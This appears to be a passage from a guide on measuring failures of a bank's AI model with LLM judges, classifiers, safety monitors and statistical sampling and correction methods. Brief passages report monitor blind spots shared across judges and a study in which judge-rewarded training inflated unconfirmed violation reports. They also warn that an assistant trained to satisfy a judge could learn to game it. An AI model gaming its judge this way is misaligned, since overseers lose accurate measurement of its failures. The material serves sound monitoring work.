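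Hua and colleagues had a panel of three models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, label the runs in their study by majority vote. To check the panel, two people read 30 runs from each of two tests. On the customer-service test, the panel and the people agreed on 27 of 30 runs. On the other test, of office tasks such as sharing files, the people found violations in five runs. The panel flagged only one of those five, along with two runs that the people had passed.

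Five violations are too few to estimate the panel's recall precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 72%. The human labelers also disagreed at first on three of the 30 runs, so some of the violations were probably debatable. But for each of the four violations the panel missed, at least two of its three models made the same mistake, even though each came from a different company. None of the three was the model that had carried out the tasks, so choosing a judge from another developer may not be enough to avoid such mistakes.

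The simplest remedy is to give the judge information that the assistant didn't have. If both models have learned the same wrong fee, the judge can still detect the error by checking the product sheet. The bank can also collect failures that customers or staff have found, and measure how many of them each judge catches. A second judge adds little protection for its cost if it misses the same failures as the first.

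A judge can also make more mistakes if developers use its labels in training. Mishra and colleagues trained a model to provoke rule violations from the booking assistant and rewarded it partly for violations that the judge reported. During one training run, reports of missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302, but the program that read the tool records confirmed none of them. If the bank's supplier trained the assistant to pass the judge's checks, the assistant might similarly learn to write whatever the judge passes, and the number of flags would fall without the answers improving.

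### Before or after sending

The delay from checking an answer before sending it depends on the type of check. Word searches and comparisons of customer codes add no noticeable delay, a guard classifier adds a fraction of a second, and a judge adds perhaps several seconds. Many assistants show their answers word by word as the model writes them, so the bank would have to hold back the text until the check had finished.

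Blocking a good answer can also do harm. A customer whose card has just been stolen may receive "I can't help with that" instead of the emergency number. If the bank blocked every output its judge flags, it would block about 11 good answers for each failure. That makes sense only if a failure does more than 11 times as much harm as a wrong block. Revealing another customer's balance probably does that much harm, but omitting a risk warning from a general answer about funds probably doesn't.

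A stricter threshold makes blocking more practical. If the judge's scores followed the two bell curves, the bank could lower the false positive rate to 0.01% and still block about 46% of the failures. It would stop roughly 460 failures and 100 good answers a month. Real scores rarely follow a bell curve that far from the centre, so the bank would have to check these figures on its own outputs.

Instead of just blocking an answer, the bank can have the model write a new one, send a standard text that staff have approved, or pass the conversation to a person. Alamdari and colleagues tried several such interventions on agents in simulated tasks. One intervention generated five possible outputs, at about five times the cost of generating one, and chose the output with the fewest predicted violations. For every combination of model and task, at least one of the interventions reduced violations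 without a significant loss in performance.

Checks that run overnight can cover the whole conversation and compare the answer with several documents, and computing may be cheaper then. But by then the customer may have acted on a wrong answer, and some actions are hard to undo. The bank should therefore check tool calls, such as blocking a card, before the software carries them out, even if it checks most text afterwards.

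It also has to decide what happens if a check before sending doesn't respond. If the judge timed out on 0.1% of outputs and the software sent them anyway, 1,000 unchecked answers would reach customers each month. Holding them back would leave 1,000 customers waiting, but this is usually safer for outputs that involve tool calls or account details.

### A stopping threshold with a guarantee

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to stop a bad output while the model is still writing it. After each step, which may be a word, a sentence or a whole reply, another model gives the text so far a safety score. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The researchers call it the CRC monitor, after conformal risk control, the method they use to choose the threshold.

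To set the threshold, the bank needs labelled outputs. Suppose n of them are acceptable, and a particular threshold would wrongly stop k of these. The bank picks the highest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest false alarm rate that it will accept. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next acceptable output will also cause a false alarm. With 9,999 acceptable outputs and ε at 1%, the threshold may wrongly stop up to 99 of them. If the bank wanted a false alarm rate of 0.01%, it would need at least 9,999 acceptable outputs, and the threshold could not stop any of them.

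The method guarantees a false alarm rate of at most ε on average over all the sets of labelled outputs the bank might have drawn. An unlucky set can still produce a threshold that pushes the rate above ε. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that keeps the rate below ε with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but its more cautious threshold catches fewer failures.

Both versions assume that the labels are right and that the labelled outputs come from the same mix as the live ones. Answers to questions that staff wrote before launch would not meet the second condition, and neither would last spring's outputs if the bank has since changed the model or started selling mortgages through the assistant. The guarantee would then no longer hold, and the monitor would not warn the bank.

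The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The same approach can limit missed failures instead, but the bank would then need labelled failures, and a random sample of 10,000 outputs contains only about ten. The monitor's catch rate depends on the model that supplies the scores. When that model had been trained for the same kind of harmful text, the monitor caught nearly all of it. It caught less than 80% when Llama Guard scored conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model.

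Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no second model, the probabilities the writing model assigned to its own words. In a test on mathematics problems, at a false alarm rate of about 30%, this signal caught about half of the wrong solutions, compared with more than 90% for a separate scoring model. With separate scoring, the alarm typically came about halfway through a wrong solution, so a bank customer reading the text as it appeared might already have seen the wrong fee.

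The false alarm rates in these experiments ranged from 5% to 50%. Even a 5% rate would interrupt about 50,000 good answers a month at the bank. The method can set much lower limits on false alarms, but the published results don't show how many failures it would still catch.

### Running the cheap checks first

The bank can save money by using a cheap check to select which outputs the judge reads. How much it saves depends on prices, which vary between vendors and change quickly. For illustration, suppose the judge costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and a small classifier costs $0.10 per million read.

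In *SafePyramid*, a conversation with a policy of about 29 rules averaged 2,800 tokens. If the bank's judge reads 3,000 tokens and writes 300, each check costs 1.35 cents, or $13,500 a month for all outputs. Checking 20 rules one at a time, with 2,000 tokens read and 100 written per rule, would cost $150,000 a month.

Now suppose the classifier reads 2,000 tokens of every output and passes on 95% of the failures and 10% of the acceptable outputs. The judge then reads 950 failures and 99,900 acceptable outputs. If the two make independent errors and reviewers cost $40 an hour, the month looks like this:

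| | Judge reads everything | Classifier first |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the judge reads | 1,000,000 | 100,850 |
| Classifier | $0 | $200 |
| Judge | $13,500 | $1,360 |
| Flagged outputs for people to review | 10,890 | 1,854 |
| Reviewers | $14,520 | $2,470 |
| Total cost | $28,020 | $4,030 |
| Failures caught | 900 | 855 |

With the classifier, the bank saves about $24,000 a month but misses 45 more failures. Running the judge on every output therefore costs about $530 for each extra failure it catches. That may be worth paying to catch a leaked balance but not a missing risk warning, so the bank could send every output that contains account details to the judge and use the classifier for the rest.

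Much of the saving is in reviewers' time, and that part depends on the independence assumption. If the judge's false flags all fell on outputs the classifier had also flagged, reviewers would still have to read nearly 10,000 of them. The classifier's recall matters even more. If it found only 25% of the failures, the best result for outputs in the Bloomberg study, the bank would catch at most 250 failures however good the judge was.

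Selecting outputs by topic is safer. A simple program can send the judge every output that mentions a product, an amount of money or a person, and drop greetings and questions about opening hours. It only has to recognise outputs in which a failure could occur, not the failures themselves. The bank should test the program on known failures and occasionally send the judge some of the outputs it dropped.

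Some flags can skip the judge. If the customer codes show that an answer contains another customer's data, a person should see the answer immediately, because a judge that is given only the text can't detect the mismatch.

Zhang and colleagues found large price differences between judge models of similar accuracy. GPT-5.5 scored 54% on a measure that gives credit for nearly correct answers, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 scored 52% at much lower cost. Before switching to a cheaper model, a bank should compare it with the more expensive one on the bank's own outputs, rule by rule.

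## Choosing which outputs people should read

Suppose the bank's reviewers have 67 hours a month, enough to read 2,000 outputs at two minutes each. They can't read all 10,890 outputs that the judge flags, and they also need to read some of the 989,110 that it passes. How the bank picks the 2,000 determines whether it can estimate its failure rate at all, and how precisely.

### Outputs, conversations and users

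The bank first has to decide whether to count failures by user, conversation or output. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. The first figure is seven times the second, although both describe the same service. If the bank's 1,000,000 outputs came from 200,000 conversations of five outputs each, its 1,000 failures could affect as many as 1,000 conversations (0.5%) or as few as 200 (0.1%).

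Nobody can convert the share of prompts that produce a failure into the share of responses that fail without knowing how the failures cluster. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an early example from the documentation of Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts (1.2%) had produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Such responses could make up anywhere from 0.24% of all responses, if each of the four prompts produced one, to 1.2%, if each produced five.

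The bank's failure rate is a share of outputs, but a reviewer often has to read the whole conversation to judge one of them. Labelling the other outputs as well would take little extra reading, but outputs from one conversation tend to be alike. If the assistant retrieves the wrong product sheet for its first answer, it will probably repeat the error in the next two, so labelling those adds little information.

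Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if outputs from the same conversation are no more alike than outputs from different ones, and 1 if all outputs in a conversation have the same label. With m outputs per conversation, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of outputs read divided by the design effect. Suppose the bank reads 400 whole conversations containing 2,000 outputs, and ρ is 0.25. The design effect is 2, so the effective sample size is 1,000, and the confidence interval is about 41% wider than it would be for 2,000 independent outputs.

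The loss can be much larger. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 2,400 outputs, about 20 per prompt. With a ρ of 0.258, they gave only as much information as 407 independent outputs. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, calculates that 500 exchanges in one long conversation could give only as much information as about 15 independent ones, though this is a deliberately cautious bound for a measure that changes very slowly. On three public collections of conversations, Schessl's corrections changed few or none of the conclusions. The bank therefore needs to estimate ρ from its own outputs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to apply clustered standard errors, a standard correction from the social sciences, to tests of language models.

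If the bank instead draws 2,000 single outputs at random from the whole month, only about 16 of them will share a conversation with another, so the correlation hardly matters. Reading whole conversations can still be better if it saves enough time. If a reviewer can label all five outputs in a conversation in four minutes, they can label 1,000 conversations in 67 hours. With a design effect of 2, those 5,000 outputs give as much information as 2,500 independent ones.

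### Why flags and complaints cannot give a rate

Even if the reviewers had time to read every flagged output, they would find the same 900 failures whether the judge had missed 100 others or 5,000.

Complaints are incomplete for other reasons. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the problem at Pinterest, a site where people post and save images. Users under-report many harms, some users don't report content they were looking for, and rare violations produce too few reports to track. Pinterest's measured rates of violating content correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. At the bank, a customer who reads that a fee is 0.4% has no reason to complain until she is charged 0.48%. The number of complaints might also double just because the bank made its "report a problem"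 button easier to find.

Flags and complaints still help the bank find individual failures to correct, but for a rate it needs a random sample.

### Simple, stratified and weighted samples

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection. If reviewers read n outputs and find x failures, the estimated failure rate is

p̂ = x/n

This works however bad the judge is, because the judge plays no part in it.

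A stratified sample uses what the bank already knows. The bank divides the outputs into groups called strata, such as flagged and unflagged, and draws a random sample from each. If stratum h contains N_h of the month's N outputs, and reviewers find x_h failures among the n_h outputs they read from it, the estimate is

p̂ = Σ (N_h/N) × (x_h/n_h)

Each stratum counts according to its size in the month's traffic, however many of its outputs people read.

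In a weighted sample, each output i has its own probability of selection, π_i, which might depend on the judge's score. Let y_i be 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The estimate, known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, adds up the outputs that people read:

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ y_i/π_i

Dividing by π_i removes the bias towards outputs that the bank chose more often. An output with a 1% chance of selection appears in one sample in 100, on average, and when it does appear it counts as 100 outputs. Over many samples, its average contribution is

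π_i × (y_i/π_i) + (1 − π_i) × 0 = y_i

which is exactly what it should be. Adding this up over all one million outputs gives the true number of failures. Poor scores make the estimate less precise, but they don't push it in either direction.

Weighting only works if every output has some chance of selection. If the software never picks conversations in Welsh, no weighting can make up for their absence. The bank also has to log each output's selection probability, because that probability may be impossible to reconstruct after the scores or settings change.

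The same division corrects a less obvious bias. Suppose the bank picks conversations at random and reads one random output from each. An output in a conversation of 20 outputs is one-tenth as likely to be read as one in a conversation of two. If the assistant makes mistakes more often in long conversations, the unweighted average will underestimate the error rate. The division corrects this by weighting each output in proportion to the number of outputs in its conversation.

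### Two thousand readings at the bank

The standard error of an estimate is roughly its typical distance from the truth over many repeated samples, and a 95% confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors either side. For a simple random sample of 2,000 outputs, it is

√(0.001 × 0.999/2,000) ≈ 0.071 percentage points

which is large compared with a failure rate of 0.1%. For a stratified sample, with W_h = N_h/N and a failure rate of p_h in each stratum, it is

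√(Σ W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h)

At the bank, 8.26% of flagged outputs are failures, compared with about 0.01% of unflagged ones. The bank can divide its 2,000 readings between them in several ways:

| Design | Flagged outputs read | Unflagged outputs read | Failures found, on average | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 22 | about 1,978 | 2 | 0.071 |
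| Strata in proportion to size | 22 | 1,978 | 2 | 0.068 |
| Equal split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 83 | 0.033 |
| Best split | about 460 | about 1,540 | 38 | 0.029 |

Sampling in proportion to size hardly helps, because a simple random sample would contain about 22 flagged outputs anyway. The equal split cuts the standard error by more than half. A simple random sample would need about 11,900 readings to match the best split.

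The best split follows a rule known as Neyman allocation, which makes the number of readings in each stratum proportional to

N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h))

The square root measures how much the labels vary within the stratum. Multiplying each stratum's size by its square root gives about 10,890 × 0.275 ≈ 3,000 for the flagged outputs and 989,110 × 0.01005 ≈ 9,940 for the unflagged ones, so about 23% of the outputs people read should be flagged ones.

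The formula needs the failure rates that the bank is trying to measure. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider it generally infeasible for this reason. But the bank can use estimates from earlier months, and moderate errors in them increase the standard error only slightly. Even the equal split, which gives flagged outputs more than twice their best share, has a standard error only about 13% above the minimum.

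Ready-made software may not help with this. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes a program that estimates the variation in each stratum from the judge's labels. If the strata are "flagged" and "unflagged", every output in a stratum has the same label, so the program would estimate no variation in either. It is better suited to strata based on product, such as mortgages, cards and savings.

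### When no unflagged failures turn up

The standard errors in the table use the true failure rates, but the bank sees only its sample. With the equal split, the 1,000 unflagged outputs will contain no failures in about 90% of months. Suppose this happens, and reviewers find 83 failures among the 1,000 flagged outputs. Each reviewed flagged output represents 10.89 flagged outputs, so the estimate is 904 failures, or 0.09%.

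The usual formula for the confidence interval estimates the variation in each stratum from the sample. Because the sample of unflagged outputs contained no failures, the estimated variation is zero, which amounts to assuming that their failure rate is exactly zero. The resulting interval of about 720 to 1,090 failures is far too narrow. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 1,000 is compatible with a failure rate of almost 0.3%, or almost 3,000 missed failures. If the judge had missed 2,000, the bank would still get a clean sample, and an equally reassuring interval, in 13% of months.

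When reviewers find an unflagged failure, the estimate rises sharply, because each unflagged output they read represents 989. If they found 83 flagged failures and one unflagged failure, the bank would estimate 1,893 failures, and the usual interval would run from below zero to about 3,840.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested the usual confidence interval, the Wald interval, in simulations. When the true share was high and the sample was smaller than 50, a nominal 95% interval sometimes contained the true value 60% of the time or less. The same problem affects shares near zero. Anglin recommends alternatives, including the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, that remain reliable near 0% and 100%.

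The bank can set a cautious upper limit by calculating an exact 97.5% limit for each stratum and adding them. This gives about 1,110 flagged and 3,640 unflagged failures, or 4,750 in total. That is far above the estimate of 904, but this sample alone would not support a much lower limit. Reading more unflagged outputs could lower it. If the bank read 1,540 of them, as the best split requires, and found no failures, the 95% limit on missed failures would fall from almost 3,000 to about 1,900.

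### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest has used a weighted sample every day for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues measure the share of views that went to posts that broke a policy, so a post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one. Each day, the software gives every post a weight:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

Here C is the number of views that day, and s is a risk score from one of Pinterest's safety models. The small positive number ε keeps low-scoring posts eligible for selection. Posts without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect selection. Pinterest sets both to 1, so doubling a post's views doubles its chance of being picked, and doubling its score almost exactly doubles that chance.

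To draw the sample, the software picks a random number U between 0 and 1 for each post, calculates −log(U)/w, and keeps the posts with the smallest results. It can do this in one pass, without holding tens of millions of posts in memory. A language model then labels the selected posts according to a policy description that experts have reviewed, and people check a random part of its work. Let p be a post's probability of selection in a single draw, which is its weight divided by the total of all weights, and let Y be 1 if it breaks the policy. The estimated share of views is

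Σ (C × Y/p) / Σ (C/p)

The safety model's score affects which posts the language model labels, but dividing by p stops it from biasing the estimate.

Dobi and colleagues compared this with sampling by views alone, using the same number of labels. In three policy areas, the share of violating posts in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times higher. Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates confidential, so the evidence on precision comes from a simulation with 300,000 invented posts, of which 0.5% broke the policy. With 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about a further 15%.

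At a γ of 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, even though a fifth of the selected posts broke the policy. If two posts have equal views and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the high-scoring post is nine times as likely to be selected when γ is 1 and 6,561 times as likely when γ is 4. At a γ of 4, a low-scoring post that is selected and breaks the policy therefore counts as much as 6,561 high-scoring ones, and a few such posts can determine the whole estimate. In the simulation, the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the labels, so 10,000 labels were worth about 100. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

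In tests with degraded scores, estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true rate on average, but the intervals became 27% wider when the degradation was moderate and 63% wider when it was severe.

The system processes more than a million posts a day, about 100 times as many as human reviewers could. It produces labels in less than 24 hours, compared with days or weeks for people, and each label costs about 95% less. These savings come from having a language model label the posts, so the model's mistakes can affect the estimate.

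Pinterest measures posts by users, which many people may see, while the bank's outputs usually have one reader each. With C equal to 1 for every output, the exposure term drops out:

w = s^γ + ε

The bank could use the judge's score as s and have people read the selected outputs. If the assistant sent the same stored answer to thousands of customers, the bank could treat that answer as one item and put C back into the formula.

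### When unequal sampling backfires

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, are more cautious. They recommend that a team without relevant earlier labels sort outputs by the judge's score into strata, usually five to ten, and sample each stratum in proportion to its size. To test different methods, they took datasets that people had already labelled, hid the labels, and revealed only those for the outputs that each method selected. One dataset contained 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems, with human labels for whether the cited evidence supported each answer.

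With 250 labels per system, proportional sampling from ten strata worked well. For one system, a simple random sample had almost three times the mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth) of the proportional sample. Liu and colleagues then read more outputs from the strata where the scores suggested that human labels would vary most. This reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

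The increase came from overconfident scores. In the stratum with the highest scores, the automatic scorer gave every answer a probability close to 1 of being supported by the evidence, but people judged only 77% of them to be supported. The method had cut the number of labels there from 25 to five because the scores implied almost no variation. For the system with the largest reduction, the five lowest strata had no variation, so moving labels elsewhere did no harm. Liu and colleagues also made the predicted probabilities more extreme, which increased the error in 26 of 27 tests.

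Their advice differs from the bank's best split mainly because their outcomes are common. The variation in a stratum, √(p(1 − p)), is 0.5 when half the answers pass and 0.4 when 20% or 80% do. Strata with common outcomes often vary by similar amounts, so unequal sampling gains little, and a mistake about which strata vary most can easily outweigh that gain. At the bank, the variation is 0.275 for flagged outputs and 0.010 for unflagged ones, so the bank should be about 27 times as likely to read a flagged output as an unflagged one. Proportional sampling would assign only 22 readings to the stratum that contains 90% of the failures.

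But unequal sampling can backfire at the bank too. Almost all the uncertainty comes from unflagged outputs. Suppose the judge has recall r, and the bank spends a share u of its n readings on unflagged outputs. The variance of the estimate is then roughly

(1 − r) × p/(u × n)

compared with p/n for a simple random sample. Unequal sampling therefore helps only if u is greater than 1 − r. In words, the share of readings spent on unflagged outputs has to exceed the share of failures that the judge misses.

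If the bank reads equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, the judge needs a recall above 50% for the estimate to be more precise than one from a simple random sample. With a recall of 25%, like that of the best guard classifier in the Bloomberg study, the standard error would be 0.086 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample. Even a judge with 90% recall wouldn't improve on the simple random sample if the bank read 1,800 flagged outputs and only 200 unflagged ones, because the standard error would again be 0.071. With a new judge, the bank should read mostly unflagged outputs until it has some evidence about the judge's recall.

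If reviewers use the first few hundred outputs they read to decide which to read next, then simply pool all the labels, the resulting confidence intervals can be unreliable. When Liu and colleagues tested this, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. The bank can avoid this problem by deciding how to divide each month's reading before it starts, based on earlier months' results.

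As a compromise, the bank could use stratified importance sampling, which means dividing outputs by product, sampling each product in proportion to its size, and favouring high-scoring outputs within each product. This guarantees that every product is represented even if the scores are poor. The bank would then use the weighted formula to calculate an estimate for each product and combine the estimates according to product size.

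Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, tested this on classification models rather than language models. In one private dataset, 0.44% of 342,035 decisions were wrong. With 500 labels, combining score weighting with stratification gave a mean squared error 6.3 times lower than simple random sampling. Score weighting alone made it 4.2 times lower, and stratification alone 2.6 times lower. With 2,500 labels, score weighting alone did slightly better than the combination, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The combination beats plain stratification only if the scores reduce the variance on average across the strata, and badly misleading scores can increase the variance.

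### What auditors and lawyers can contribute

Auditors have long used samples to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a manager approved each payment. In this method, called attribute sampling, they decide in advance the highest error rate they will tolerate and how confident they need to be. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of payments lack approval, an auditor can check 59 payments, provided that all 59 were approved. A plan that allows one missing approval requires checking 93 payments.

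The bank could set a similar limit before it reads anything. Suppose it will tolerate at most 500 missed failures a month. To check that the judge meets this limit, the bank would need to read about 5,900 unflagged outputs, which takes almost 200 hours, and find no failures. The judge actually misses only 100 a month, but it would pass this test just 55% of the time. Allowing one failure would raise that to 75% but require reading about 9,400 outputs. Auditors can use small samples because they often tolerate error rates of several per cent, about a hundred times the bank's limit.

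Auditors also have to investigate the cause of each error they find. The same practice is useful for reviewing model outputs, because a single unflagged failure may come from an outdated page that has affected hundreds of customers.

Lawyers in large American lawsuits face a problem closer to the bank's. Software sorts millions of documents into those that may be relevant and those that nobody will read. To check the software, lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents and estimate what share of all discarded documents are relevant. This share is called elusion, and the check is an elusion test. For the bank, elusion is the share of unflagged outputs that are failures, about 0.01%.

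Recall can be poor even when the elusion rate is low, because so many outputs go unflagged. If the bank finds no failures in a sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs, elusion is probably below 0.3%. But 0.3% of all 989,110 unflagged outputs is almost 3,000 failures. If the judge had caught 900 failures and missed that many, its recall would be only 23%. The bank should therefore convert elusion into a number of missed failures and a range for recall before reporting it.

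A 2018 court order in an American price-fixing case about chicken required a more thorough check, using a sample of 500 documents reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 the software had excluded. An expert had to label all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The bank can do the same by mixing flagged outputs, unflagged outputs and some that staff have already reviewed into one queue. This would reveal reviewers' mistakes as well as failures the automated judge missed.

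## Estimating the failure rate when the judge makes mistakes

The bank's judge labels all 1,000,000 outputs a month, while its reviewers can read about 2,000. The bank could estimate the failure rate from the judge's labels and use the reviewers only to correct for the judge's mistakes. This works well when failures are common, but when they are as rare as the bank's, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one that doesn't use the judge's labels.

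### From the judge's count to the failure rate

Let p be the true failure rate, r the judge's recall and f its false positive rate. The judge flags a share r of the failures and a share f of everything else, so the rate it reports is

q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

For the bank assistant, this is

0.9 × 0.1% + 1% × 99.9% = 1.09%

which is eleven times the true rate. A judge's figure can also be too low. At a failure rate of about 9.1%, the bank's judge would miss as many failures as it wrongly flagged, and its figure would be exactly right. At higher rates it would miss more than it wrongly flagged.

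If the bank knows r and f, it can solve the equation for p:

p = (q − f)/(r − f)

(1.089% − 1%)/(90% − 1%) = 0.1%

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also make mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language model judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in r and f as well as in q. In the paper's simulations, a judge accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones. With 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the judge's raw figure almost never did.

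### Why the correction breaks down when failures are rare

The bank has to estimate the false positive rate, and a tiny error in it can swamp the failure rate. Suppose the bank assumes that f is 1%. The true failure rate is 0.1% in every row of this table:

| Actual false positive rate | Rate the judge reports | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90% | 0.989% | −0.012% |
| 0.95% | 1.039% | 0.044% |
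| 1.00% | 1.089% | 0.100% |
| 1.05% | 1.139% | 0.156% |
| 1.10% | 1.189% | 0.212% |

An error of 0.05 percentage points, or five acceptable outputs in 10,000, moves the answer by more than half. To know f to within 0.05 points, the bank would need

1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0005² ≈ 152,000

labelled acceptable outputs, which would take people about 5,100 hours to read. If they read 152,000 random outputs instead and simply counted the failures, they would know the failure rate to within 0.016 points. The bank would get a better answer from the same work, without using the judge.

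Errors in recall distort the estimate much less than errors in the false positive rate. If the judge's recall were 80% instead of the assumed 90%, the corrected rate would be 0.089%. An error in f shifts the corrected rate (1 − p)/p times as much as the same error in r, or 999 times as much at the bank. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ratio for a related method and warns that false positive rates need particular care because modern models rarely fail.

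Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than having people label the same number of random outputs. They tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. To meet the condition, the bank's judge would need a false positive rate below about 0.07%, but its actual rate is 1%.

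When failures are rare, the judge is more useful for choosing which outputs people read than for counting failures. The best stratified sample of 2,000 outputs gives a standard error of 0.029 percentage points. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with 2,000 labelled acceptable outputs, gives a standard error of about 0.25 points, even if the bank knows the judge's recall exactly.

### Prediction-powered inference

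A newer method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge's average directly, so the bank doesn't have to estimate r or f. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. At the bank, it would work like this:

1. The judge labels all the month's outputs and flags 1.089% of them.
2. The bank draws 2,000 outputs at random, and people label them without seeing the judge's labels. Suppose they find two failures, or 0.1%.
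3. The bank looks up the judge's labels for the same 2,000 outputs. Suppose it flagged 22, or 1.1%, so it was 1.0 point too high.
4. The bank subtracts that 1.0 point from 1.089% and gets 0.089%.

If y is the human label and j the judge's label, each 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of outputs people read, the estimate is

p̂ = q + (1/n) × Σ (y_i − j_i)

Over many samples, this estimate averages out to the true rate, however bad the judge is, but it becomes less precise the more often people and the judge disagree. If they disagree on a share d of outputs, the standard error is roughly √(d/n). The bank's judge makes 9,990 false flags and misses 100 failures, so d is about 1% and the standard error is 0.22 percentage points. Human labels alone, on a simple random sample of 2,000 outputs, give a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. As a rule of thumb, the estimate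 is more precise than human labels alone only if the judge's mistakes are rarer than the failures.

An improved version, PPI++, adjusts how much the judge counts. It starts from the human result and adds a share λ of the difference between the judge's average for the whole month, q, and its average for the sample, q_s:

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ y_i + λ × (q − q_s)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 gives the estimate from human labels alone. The best λ for the bank is about 0.08, which gives an estimate of 0.099%. Merad and colleagues explain that, with enough labels, using the best λ never makes the estimate less precise than using human labels alone.

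At the bank, though, it makes the estimate only slightly more precise. The standard error falls from 0.071 to 0.068 percentage points, which is what about 2,160 human labels would give without the judge, instead of 2,000. The judge's million labels, which cost $13,500 at the prices assumed earlier, save about five hours of reading. If 20% of outputs were failures, 2,000 human labels combined with the same judge's labels would give an estimate as precise as about 11,700 human labels alone.

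Merad and colleagues tested the approach on 568 conversations with AI assistants. Experts had marked 52.5% of them as risky, while the judge marked 65.5%. With only 100 expert labels, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, while intervals based on the judge alone rarely contained it. A bank could expect similar benefits when it measures something common, such as whether answers are complete.

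### Which correction to choose

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods mathematically. With large samples and yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be. The original prediction-powered method ranks second in precision, and the Rogan–Gladen correction ranks last.

They also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4's answers to those of three other models, using human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average. Those from the original method were 35 to 44 points wide, and those from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information. The judges in this test were weak, some barely better than chance. The true rate in the paper's simulations was never below 10%, a hundred times the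 bank's rate. The differences in width between the methods may therefore not be the same size for the bank, but the methods rank in the same order in the bank's figures.

Shen and colleagues tried to estimate the failure rate more accurately from a small number of human labels. Their method looks for the failure rate, judge recall and judge false positive rate that together best fit the human and judge labels. It keeps the judge's recall and false positive rate within ranges estimated from the human labels, which can bias the estimate slightly but stops a few unusual labels from distorting it badly. On sets of toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. A version that treated outputs separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, which makes the typical error about 16% smaller.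 The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

The bank would probably gain less. Suppose people read 2,000 random outputs and find two failures, both of which the judge flagged, and 20 false flags. The method would then put the judge's recall between 50% and 96% and its false positive rate between about 0.8% and 1.3%. With those ranges, the judge's flag rate of 1.09% is compatible with any failure rate from zero to about 0.6%, which adds little to what the human labels already show.

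### A warning sign, and a comparison that came out backwards

The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is a standard measure of test quality called Youden's J:

J = r − f

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags failures and acceptable outputs equally often. The correction multiplies errors by 1/J. The bank's judge has a J of 0.89, so errors grow by 12%. With PROBE's judge, whose J was about 0.17, they would be almost six times as large.

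*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends using J as a warning sign rather than a test that a judge can pass. A low J means any estimate based on the judge deserves caution. The bank's case shows that a high J is less informative, because J doesn't depend on how rare failures are.

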